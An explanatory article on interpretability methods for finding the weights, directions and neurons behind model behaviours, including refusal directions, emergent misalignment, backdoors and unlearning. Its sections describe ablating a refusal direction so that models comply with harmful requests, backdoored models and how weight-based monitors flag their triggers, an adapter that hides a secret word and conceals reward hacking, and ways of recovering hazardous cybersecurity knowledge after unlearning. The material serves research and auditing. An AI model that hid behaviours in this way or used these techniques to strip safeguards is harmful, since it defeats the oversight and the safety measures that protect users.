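# How researchers find the weights and features behind a model's behaviour

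## What is being located inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its developers choose the architecture and the data. An automatic training procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions are good, so nobody writes the part that refuses a request or recalls a capital city. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such parts after training and try to work out what they do. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a practical standard for the field: someone who understands a network's mechanisms should be able to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or use that knowledge in some other way, such as to control the network.

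Researchers often start with a behaviour that someone has already noticed. For example, a model might refuse harmless requests, or give criminal advice after training on car repair. The researchers want to know which of the model's numbers are responsible. This question is vague because a model contains several kinds of thing they could look for, and "responsible" has several meanings.

### One token through a transformer

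Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass every token of the input through a stack of layers. Take the prompt "The capital of France is" and follow its last token, "is". An embedding table supplies a vector for that token, from a few hundred numbers long in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. If $x_i^{(l)}$ stands for the residual stream of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, then the layer makes two additions (apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation):

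$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

Only the attention term depends on other tokens, namely all those from the first up to token $i$. It is a sum over attention heads. Each head gives a weight $A_{ij}$ to every token $j$ so far and adds

$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

to the stream at token $i$, where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are weight matrices of that head. A head with a large weight on "France" can therefore carry information about France over to "is", the position at which the model has to predict the next word. The usual presentation stacks the results of all the heads and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this is equivalent to the sum, and the sum is the more useful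 form here, since it makes each head a thing that one can measure or remove by itself.

The MLP term works on one position at a time. Each of its hidden units, called neurons, computes a single number from the residual stream using a non-linear function, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the stream at "is" into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. "Paris" should have one of the highest probabilities.

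Since the residual stream is a sum, its final value splits into the embedding plus whatever each head and each MLP layer added, and researchers can calculate how much each term directly raised the logit for "Paris". This calculation leaves out indirect effects. A head in layer 5 may add nothing that directly favours "Paris" and still be indispensable, because neurons in layer 20 compute their activations from what it added.

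### Weights, activations and features

A chat model uses the same weights when it refuses to write a defamatory article and when it answers a question about yoga, but it computes new activations for each prompt. If the activations on refused prompts differ from those on answered prompts in a consistent direction, that direction is a candidate for a refusal feature.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction with very little machinery. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model, averaged the residual stream over each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

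$$r = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmful}} x \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmless}} x.$$

They repeated this at every layer and at each template token after the user's instruction, and kept the candidate that worked best on separate validation prompts. Adding $r$ to the stream made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. When they removed $r$, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Both effects appeared in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

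The question "Where is refusal?" can have three kinds of answer: a place in the computation (a layer and a token position), a direction in the activations at that place, or the weights that write along that direction. The three are connected. Arditi and colleagues show that erasing the direction from every activation is mathematically equivalent to editing the weights once so that no component writes along it.

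### Neurons and superposition

A direction in a space of several thousand dimensions is hard to search for, and neurons look like a more natural unit. The non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so it at least makes sense to ask what a particular neuron does. A single coordinate of the residual stream has no meaning in itself, because one could rotate the stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing any of the model's outputs.

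Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Some neurons in vision models, for example, fire for both poetry and dice. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has about 307,000 neurons. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the later model GPT-4 could write short explanations capturing more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of these neurons, or under 2 per cent.

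A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies this in a network small enough to inspect. The network compresses five features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the features are active most of the time, the network keeps the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If each is active only rarely, the network keeps more than two, along directions that are no longer at right angles. Because these directions overlap, one active feature also looks like a slight activation of its neighbours. But rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a negative bias $b$ together with the ReLU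 removes small false signals.

If large models do the same, a single neuron takes part in many features and is a poor place to look for any of them. The toy network does not establish that they do, and its builders found it very unclear what carries over to real models. Researchers also now dispute how poor a place neurons are to look. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Piotrowski, 2026) both find that neurons are a better unit of analysis than most of the field had assumed.

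### Fine-tuning and what it can leave behind

A chat model starts out as a base model, which learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. This is fine-tuning, and in its full form it may change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, which the paper *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For an original matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $\tilde d$ columns, the new matrix is

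$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\tilde d$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a scaling number that the user chooses. (The $r$ here is the rank of the adapter and has nothing to do with the refusal direction.) For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536 numbers, against some 16.8 million in $W_0$. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 the method could cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

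An adapter makes a behaviour easier to locate because every change from fine-tuning is in $BA$, which researchers can switch off. A rank-1 adapter is simpler still, because $A$ is a single row and $B$ is a single column. For any input, the adapter computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the layer's output.

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave broadly, on subjects the examples didn't cover. For example, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they then asked it for quick ways to make money, the first item on its list was robbing a bank. This differs from a loss of refusals, where the user has to ask for something harmful. Bad content alone doesn't seem to explain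 emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that in the original experiment, training on insecure code produced the effect, but training on insecure code with a benign educational framing did not. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears even with single rank-1 adapters, and researchers still disagree about why such narrow data generalises so widely.

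Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data that is not visibly related to the trait. For example, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it generate sequences of numbers. They remove anything that is not a number, then train a "student" model on the sequences. The student sometimes comes to name the cat as its favourite animal.

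Cases like these are useful as test subjects because the investigator knows what training put in and can check whether a method finds it. In alignment research, a "model organism" is a model deliberately trained to show an odd behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a recent example, for studying models that recognise they are being tested without writing so. Sharkey and colleagues use the term in an older sense, for a standard network, such as GPT-2, that many groups study in depth, much as biologists study the fruit fly.

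### Reading, ablation and steering

Three basic operations recur in nearly every method. The logit lens reads a vector. It takes the residual stream $h_\ell$ at some intermediate layer $\ell$ and applies the model's own final step to it early:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

The result ranks the whole vocabulary as if the model had to answer at that layer. Early layers often give superficial or apparently unrelated words, and later ones converge on the final answer. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that a word at the top of the ranking in layer 10 may no longer rank highly by the final layer, and that information later layers rely on may not appear near the top.

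A middle layer also may not store a concept along the direction that $W_U$ uses to decode it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a translation for each layer to match the model's final output. But training towards the final output introduces its own bias. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that on prompts that need an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip the step and show the final answer.

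The more recent Jacobian lens replaces $h_\ell$ in the formula with $J_\ell h_\ell$. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change in the stream at layer $\ell$ changes the stream at the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones, averaged over many prompts. Researchers can also use its vectors for steering, which the older lenses hardly allow. The lens still reads out only single tokens, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it is most informative in the middle-to-late layers, roughly 38 to 92 per cent of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5.

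Ablation removes something. One can set a neuron or a head to zero, or to its average over a dataset, which is less likely to put the model in a state that it never normally enters. To ablate a direction, one subtracts the part of each activation that lies along it. With $\hat r$ as the direction scaled to length 1,

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r.$$

Steering adds a multiple of the direction $\hat r$ to $x$: $x' = x + \alpha \hat r$, where $\alpha$ now sets the strength. In two dimensions, with $x = (3, 4)$ and $\hat r = (0, 1)$, ablation gives $(3, 0)$ and steering with $\alpha = 2$ gives $(3, 6)$. Usable strengths vary widely between models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) needed $\alpha = 100$ to steer one Gemma model and 2.5 for a Llama model. A change in behaviour after ablation or steering is only weak evidence that the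 chosen direction or component is responsible, unless researchers have made the same edit to a random one and not seen the change.

### What "responsible" can mean

The weakest sense is correlation, which means the part is active when the behaviour occurs. Correlation is easy to establish but can easily mislead. Sharkey and colleagues point out that people can find plausible-looking explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions if they rely on the inputs that most activate those directions.

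A part is necessary if the behaviour disappears when one ablates it. It is sufficient if the part can bring the behaviour about. Sufficiency has two versions that are worth keeping apart, since steering shows only that adding a direction can cause the behaviour, whereas a stricter test keeps the located part, ablates everything else, and looks at whether the behaviour survives. Arora and colleagues use the strict version for circuits. Let $m$ be some measurement of the behaviour, such as how far the logit for "are" exceeds that for "is" after "The parents". Then

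$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the intact model, $C$ the model with everything outside the circuit at its average value, and $\varnothing$ the model with everything at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit suffices. For necessity they ablate the circuit itself, put the result in place of $m(C)$, and look for a score of 0.

Later work narrows the claim by Arditi and colleagues that their refusal direction is both necessary and sufficient. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions were clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), yet steering along any of them raised refusals in much the same way. Many directions are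 therefore sufficient, and successful steering along one does not show that the model ordinarily uses it. With the safety direction ablated, the model still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of the incomplete, unsupported and similar requests, so that direction is only partly necessary. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) cites other work showing that models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal, and at different token positions.

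Finally, "responsible" can refer to the place where training put the behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With a rank-32 adapter, "wolf" appeared in 50.4 per cent of answers to questions about animal preferences, against 8.9 per cent before training. The figure was 12.9 per cent when the default system prompt, which names the model as Qwen, was replaced with an empty one.

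In similar student models with a preference for cats or eagles, researchers switched the adapters on and off token by token. Adapters that were active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect, while adapters that were active everywhere else produced very little. The important part of the change was at that word, in the MLP layers of the first half of the model. But when the researchers copied the outputs of those layers into a model without adapters, the preference appeared from many other token positions too, so the signal can work at positions other than the one where training put it.

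### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mostly on what the investigator has available. An investigator who has a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning would naturally compare the two models' weights, or their activations on the same prompts, because most of what the models share is irrelevant to the new behaviour.

When researchers don't have the earlier model, their next best option is to compare pairs of contrasting prompts. In activation patching, they run the model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", copy activations from the second run into the first, and see which copies change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". This method can find only what differs between the prompts, so it misses whatever makes the model answer with a city, because that is the same in both runs.

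An investigator with neither an earlier model nor a good contrast, perhaps because nobody yet knows what the behaviour is, has to decompose the activations into features and search among them. This method needs the least information in advance but requires the most interpretation, because the features are unlabelled and may number in the millions.

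## Comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning

An investigator who has both the base model and the fine-tuned model can begin by subtracting one from the other. For each weight matrix,

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

This calculation uses no prompts, so it is useful when nobody knows which prompts would bring out the behaviour. For example, a backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. An investigator who never types the trigger will see nothing odd in the model's outputs or activations, but $\Delta W$ still contains whatever changes training made to install the backdoor. The difficulty is that $\Delta W$ has as many entries as the model has weights.

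### Reducing the change to a few directions

The crudest way to summarise the change in a weight matrix is by its size. The Frobenius norm $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta W$. Dividing it by $\lVert W_{\text{base}} \rVert_F$ gives a relative change that researchers can compare across layers, or between attention and MLP matrices. If the MLP matrices in layers 10 to 14 changed by 3 per cent and all other matrices by 0.5 per cent, those layers are a sensible place to look first.

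To find out what the change does, researchers take its singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T.$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the input and each $u_i$ a direction in the output, all of length 1. The singular values $\sigma_i$ run from largest to smallest. For an input activation $a$, fine-tuning has changed the output of the matrix by

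$$\Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (v_i \cdot a)\, u_i,$$

so one can read the decomposition as a list of rules: as far as the input lies along $v_i$, add that much of $\sigma_i u_i$.

A two-dimensional case has only one rule:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx 0.67 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.45 & 0.89 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The change has rank one and singular value 0.67, and it affects only output 1. The input $(1, 2)$ lies along $(0.45, 0.89)$, and the change adds $0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5$ to its output 1. The input $(2, -1)$ is at right angles to that direction, so the change adds $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$ and the fine-tuned matrix gives the same result as the old one.

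In a language model, $v_1$ and $u_1$ have thousands of entries and no labels. To interpret them, researchers collect the passages of text whose activations lie furthest along them or, if the matrix writes to the residual stream, apply the logit lens to $u_1$. They can then test the interpretation by editing the weights. Subtracting $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T$ from the fine-tuned matrix tests whether that part of the training was necessary for the behaviour, and adding it to the same matrix in the base model tests whether it was sufficient. Training determines the size of this edit, unlike steering with a hand-picked strength.

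### Adding and subtracting the whole change

One can also leave $\Delta W$ in one piece. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines a task vector $\tau$ as the difference between fine-tuned and base weights over the whole model, and applies it to any model of the same architecture with weights $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda \tau.$$

If $\theta$ is the base model, $\lambda = 1$ gives the fine-tuned model. A negative $\lambda$ moves the base model's weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning, and adding several task vectors to the base model gives a model that can do several tasks.

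Tests that subtract a task vector need a control task, because a large enough subtraction would ruin a model's performance on every task. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) describes the usual score as the lowest accuracy reachable on the target task while the model keeps at least 95 per cent of its performance on the control task. When task vectors are added, the natural comparison is with models fine-tuned on one task each. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) says that current ways of combining task vectors have yet to realise their full potential.

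Task vectors reveal little about which weights produce a behaviour. If subtracting one removes the behaviour without badly damaging the model's other abilities, this shows that the behaviour can be removed separately and that it depends on $\Delta W$, which the investigator already had reason to believe. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) tries to have the model describe the whole difference. An extra adapter is trained to answer questions about weight changes. The investigator adds it to a fine-tuned model and asks in ordinary language what the fine-tuning did. The answer is only text from a model, so the investigator should treat it as a hypothesis to test.

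### Monitoring a model through its weight change

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) used the singular vectors of $\Delta W$ to monitor fine-tuned models for warning signs. It built on two earlier findings. Safety fine-tuning changed activations most along the top singular vectors of $\Delta W$, and the $\Delta W$ from instruction tuning worked when researchers added it to a different model of the same architecture.

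The method uses the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream: the attention block's output projection and the MLP's down-projection. It takes the top 20 output directions $u_i$ from each matrix, giving 40 per layer, or 1,280 in a 32-layer model. While the model runs on ordinary traffic, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction, and records the lowest and highest values so far. If a token's similarity falls outside this range, the monitor raises an alarm and widens the range to include it.

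False alarms become rarer as more samples arrive. If all the traffic is ordinary, the $n$th sample has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new record high along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a record low. With $t$ directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$.

The main test was on chat models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight of nine set-ups, the monitor flagged between 93 and 100 per cent of the triggered completions, with false alarms on under 1 per cent of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, it flagged only 67 per cent. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI" and were common in the ordinary traffic. They got a much better result with other trigger words.

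For one poisoned model, a principal component analysis of the activations alone separated triggered from untriggered prompts when it had 313 triggered examples, but not when it had 10. A single direction from $\Delta W$ separated them cleanly with no examples. That direction was the twelfth in the attention output matrix of layer 4, so someone who checked only the first few directions of each matrix would have missed it.

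Zhong and Raghunathan also audited OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, three open chat models with no known fault. They ran a million transcripts through each model and had GPT-5.1 summarise the 20 most extreme transcripts for each direction. The word "emoji" appeared in the summaries of 26 directions for Qwen, one for OLMo and two for Llama. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emoji in 50 per cent of its answers, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent. Qwen was highest on both measures, but OLMo used emoji more often than Llama despite having fewer emoji directions, so the number of directions is a poor measure of how strong a habit is. Similarly, mathematics made up 5 to 8 per cent of the OLMo fine-tuning examples they sampled, but the summaries mentioned it for only 1.5 per cent of OLMo's directions.

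This kind of audit also loses part of the advantage of working from weights. The directions come from $\Delta W$ alone, but an auditor who uses transcripts to interpret them can recognise only behaviours that occur in those transcripts. If nobody has typed a backdoor's trigger, the auditor won't recognise the backdoor, although the monitor may still detect its first use.

### Rank-one adapters and emergent misalignment

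The decomposition of a rank-one adapter can be read directly from its weights, because $B$ points along $u_1$, $A$ points along $v_1$, and there is no second direction. It isn't obvious that such a small change can do anything interesting. *When Is Rank-1 Enough?* (2026) points out that a random starting direction in a space of about a thousand dimensions is almost at right angles to the useful direction, which can make rank-one training unstable or make it fail.

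Turner and colleagues nevertheless produced emergent misalignment this way in 2025, using narrow datasets such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice. They also reported a sharp transition during training, which suggested that a model's shift into misalignment might be visible in its weights. To check this, Rao, Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-one adapter on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again, using 6,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. Every 25 steps they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions, and a judge model scored the answers for alignment and coherence.

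To detect a turn in the weights, they compared where an adapter vector $b$ had come from with where it was going:

$$\cos\!\left(b_{t+5} - b_t,\; b_{t-5} - b_t\right).$$

A vector moving in a straight line scores −1, and one that doubles back scores +1. In the first phase, the score jumped at around step 200. It did not jump in the later phases, and the signature did not consistently coincide with misaligned behaviour across training.

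$\Delta W$ also contains everything else that set the training data apart, including the length of the answers, and the decomposition doesn't show which part is the misalignment. Answer length affected Rao and colleagues' behavioural results. Forty examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and further training on risky advice then failed to bring it back, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

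*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) starts from a small set of directions that exist in the model before fine-tuning. Adding them to the original model's activations makes it more misaligned than the fine-tuned model is. Surprisingly, fine-tuning does not need to write along these directions to cause misalignment. Blocking every update along them in the two kinds of matrix that write to the residual stream left misalignment almost unchanged, at 26.6 per cent compared with 26.7 per cent without the block. Allowing only the updates along them was enough to cause some misalignment, at 11.5 per cent, though the model also learned its narrow task much less well.

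A likely explanation is that the base model already has weights that write along the persona directions, and fine-tuning only has to trigger them by changing weights elsewhere. If so, the leading directions of $\Delta W$ show what training changed, which may be several steps away from the part of the model that produces the behaviour.

### Comparing two models neuron by neuron

Singular vectors are mixtures of many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap argue that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work had assumed. In *Part 2* (2026), they compare each MLP neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model.

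If fine-tuning turns a neuron's activation $a$ and output vector $d$ into $a'$ and $d'$, then what the neuron adds to the residual stream has changed by

$$a'd' - ad = (a' - a)\,d + a'\,(d' - d).$$

A researcher can reuse a label for what the neuron writes in the base model only when the first term dominates, because the neuron then writes the same thing as before, more or less strongly. When the second term dominates, training has changed what the neuron writes.

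Shone and Dunlap studied model organisms of backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. In each, they looked for the neurons behind the trained behaviour. They described each neuron by the passages that activate it and the tokens that the Jacobian lens gives for its output vector. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This makes comparing the weights useful for audits, because descriptions of the neurons already exist before anyone knows what the fine-tuning was for.

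They tested this on 68 low-rank adapters, 58 with a hidden behaviour and 10 clean. The figures are in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). The behaviours included false facts, reward hacking and a secret word that the model gives hints about but never admits to. The auditor was another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, which received a folder for each adapter and no description of its training. It examined each of the 58 three times with each set of tools:

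| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Also steering along the largest directions of the fine-tuning change | 61% |
| Also the neuron readings | 75% |

Most of the gain came from the leading directions of the change, and the neuron readings added another 14 points. One adapter made the model bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. No audit prompt mentioned 2027 and the behaviour never appeared, yet the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. The percentages exclude the clean adapters, so they don't show how often an auditor reported something that wasn't there. Claude Opus 5.5 was also the judge, and it had access to the training descriptions.

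### What unlearning leaves in the weights

Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget something, such as how to break into computers. Developers usually test whether it worked by asking the model questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap took public checkpoints produced by various unlearning methods for WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, and looked for what had changed inside the models.

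Some of these models scored close to 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four letters. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

The methods hid the knowledge in two ways. Some in effect installed a backdoor triggered by cybersecurity text. Such text sets off a disturbance that spreads through the model's computation and spoils the answer. The methods that looked best on the ordinary exam worked this way. For two of them, K-FADE and CUT, the disturbance was mostly a shift in one direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions on which the model ranked the correct answer first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent.

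The unlearning methods gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR act near the output. The answer seems to form in the middle layers, and later layers then suppress it. These methods made neurons that are active on all kinds of text fire 3 to 50 times more strongly, or hundreds of times more strongly with TAR. In several unlearned models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers the top-ranked outputs again.

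Other methods support this conclusion. Zhong and Raghunathan used the singular vectors of $\Delta W$ to steer Zephyr-RMU, a model that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and recovered 77 per cent of its original performance on the biology questions and 39 per cent on the cybersecurity ones. In 2024, Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly deleted facts, then tested the models on others that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on the second set returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, reports a Microsoft Research study that found a similar gap without examining the weights, by changing the questions and using strategic prompts.

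Hiding does not explain every result, though. Nine of the 23 checkpoints did not keep the correct answer ranked first for most questions. Zhong and Raghunathan's steering worked less well on a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books than on the others they tried, and they suspect that its training had edited the knowledge more deeply.

### Does fine-tuning build anything new?

The idea that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing capabilities is older than these studies. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. It typically added what they call a wrapper, a minimal transformation on top of a capability that makes the capability appear to have changed. When they trained the model further on a related task, the old capability returned within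 a few gradient steps. They warned that developers could unintentionally remove a safety wrapper in the same way.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied why models fine-tuned on mathematics become much better at entity tracking, such as keeping track of which object is in which box. Primarily the same circuit tracked entities before and after fine-tuning. When run inside a fine-tuned model, the circuit found in the original model even outperformed the full original model. Most of the improvement came from better handling of information about position.

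More recent work extends this to misbehaviour. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed a sparse set of weights identified in one domain, then fine-tuned the model on harmful data from another. Emergent misalignment fell substantially, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning on each dataset creates a separate mechanism. Given this result, the persona directions and Shone and Dunlap's work on neurons, the best default assumption is that narrow fine-tuning reuses mechanisms the model already has. None of these experiments tested the long reinforcement learning runs that developers use to give models new skills, so the conclusion may not apply to them.

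### How the size of a change can mislead

Reuse of the base model's mechanisms also explains why small weight changes can have large effects. If the base model already contains a mechanism for harmful advice or for refusing, training only needs to turn it on or off, and a rank-one adapter is enough to do that. Ranking layers by $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F$ can therefore put the layer containing this change near the bottom.

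It is just as easy to overestimate a change's effect from its size, because a large $\Delta W$ can leave the model's outputs unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, even if $\Delta W$ were multiplied by a hundred, the input $(2, -1)$ would still give the same output as before. If all the model's inputs lie in such directions, the change has no effect, however large it is. A simpler example is doubling all the weights into a ReLU neuron, along with its bias, and halving the weights out of it. $\Delta W$ is then large in two matrices, but the model's outputs are exactly the same.

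Finally, to do the subtraction, researchers need the checkpoint that fine-tuning started from. This is often easy to get for open models. By July 2025, Hugging Face hosted over 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B, whose original weights anyone can download. For other models, the developer may never have released the base model. Zhong and Raghunathan tried using the singular vectors of the fine-tuned weights alone. Detection was perfect for some models and hardly better than chance for others.

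## Comparing the activations before and after fine-tuning

An investigator with both models can also run them on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. For the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $j$,

$$\delta_{\ell,j} = h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{\ell,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,j}.$$

The difference in activations is a far smaller vector than $\Delta W$, and it leaves out weight changes that don't affect how the model processes the given text. After narrow fine-tuning, it can reveal the new behaviour even on text that doesn't bring that behaviour out.

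### Safety neurons

In an early study of this kind, *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used text where the behaviour was sure to matter. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters to follow instructions, then trained them further to prefer harmless answers. Their training method only multiplies each neuron's activation by a learned factor. The weights into and out of a neuron stay the same, so its activations can be compared before and after training.

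Both models read the same prompts and answers. Each neuron $i$ then received a change score, the root mean square of the difference in its activation over all $N$ answer tokens:

$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{\text{after}}(t) - a_i^{\text{before}}(t)\right)^2}.$$

A high score shows only that safety training changed how strongly a neuron fires. To test whether these changes affected the model's behaviour, the researchers had the model without safety training write answers one token at a time. Before each token, they ran the safety-trained model on the text so far and copied the activations of its top-scoring neurons into the other model.

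A separate model scored the answers, giving lower numbers to safer text. When the researchers transplanted 20,000 neurons, between 3 and 6 per cent of the total, the instruction-tuned Llama 2's score on a set of harmful prompts fell from −2.4 to −12.0. The safety-trained version scored −11.8. Transplanting the same number of random neurons had no effect. Chen and colleagues say the transplants recovered more than 90 per cent of safety performance overall. That figure is a little high for Gemma, whose score fell from −8.2 to −12.6, about four-fifths of the way to the target of −13.6.

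The name "safety neurons" is also misleading, because many of the same neurons had high scores when the researchers trained for helpfulness instead. When they copied the helpful model's activations at about 15,000 shared neurons into the safety-trained model, that model became more helpful and less safe. The output vectors of the top neurons favoured things like food words and closing brackets, which have no visible connection to safety. The study located neurons that carry the effect of safety training but didn't explain how they do so. The method also starts from prompts that test safety, so it is little help to an investigator who doesn't know what the fine-tuning was for.

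### The Activation Difference Lens

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used text unrelated to the fine-tuning to compare a model's activations before and after it. They called their method the Activation Difference Lens. They tested it on several models, including a small Gemma model fine-tuned on 40,000 synthetic documents containing false tips about baking cakes. The investigator is supposed to discover what the model was trained on without seeing the documents.

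Researchers first run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text and compute the activation difference $\delta$ at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. Averaging over the samples gives one vector per position, $\bar\delta_1$ to $\bar\delta_5$. Differences that depend on the particular passage tend to cancel out, leaving what fine-tuning adds regardless of the text.

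The next step is to translate these vectors into words. The logit lens can do this, but a Patchscope worked better. A Patchscope reads an activation by inserting it into a different prompt and letting the model continue from there. *Patchscopes* (2024) set this out as a general framework, in which one chooses the prompt, position, model and layer that the activation comes from, and the same four things for where it goes. The logit lens is a special case. Minder and colleagues used a prompt of this form:

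man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?

The researchers replaced the residual stream at the question mark in the prompt with a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ and recorded the most probable next tokens. Each earlier item in the prompt is a word followed by itself, so the model tends to produce a word for whatever the inserted vector represents. For the cake model, the top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful".

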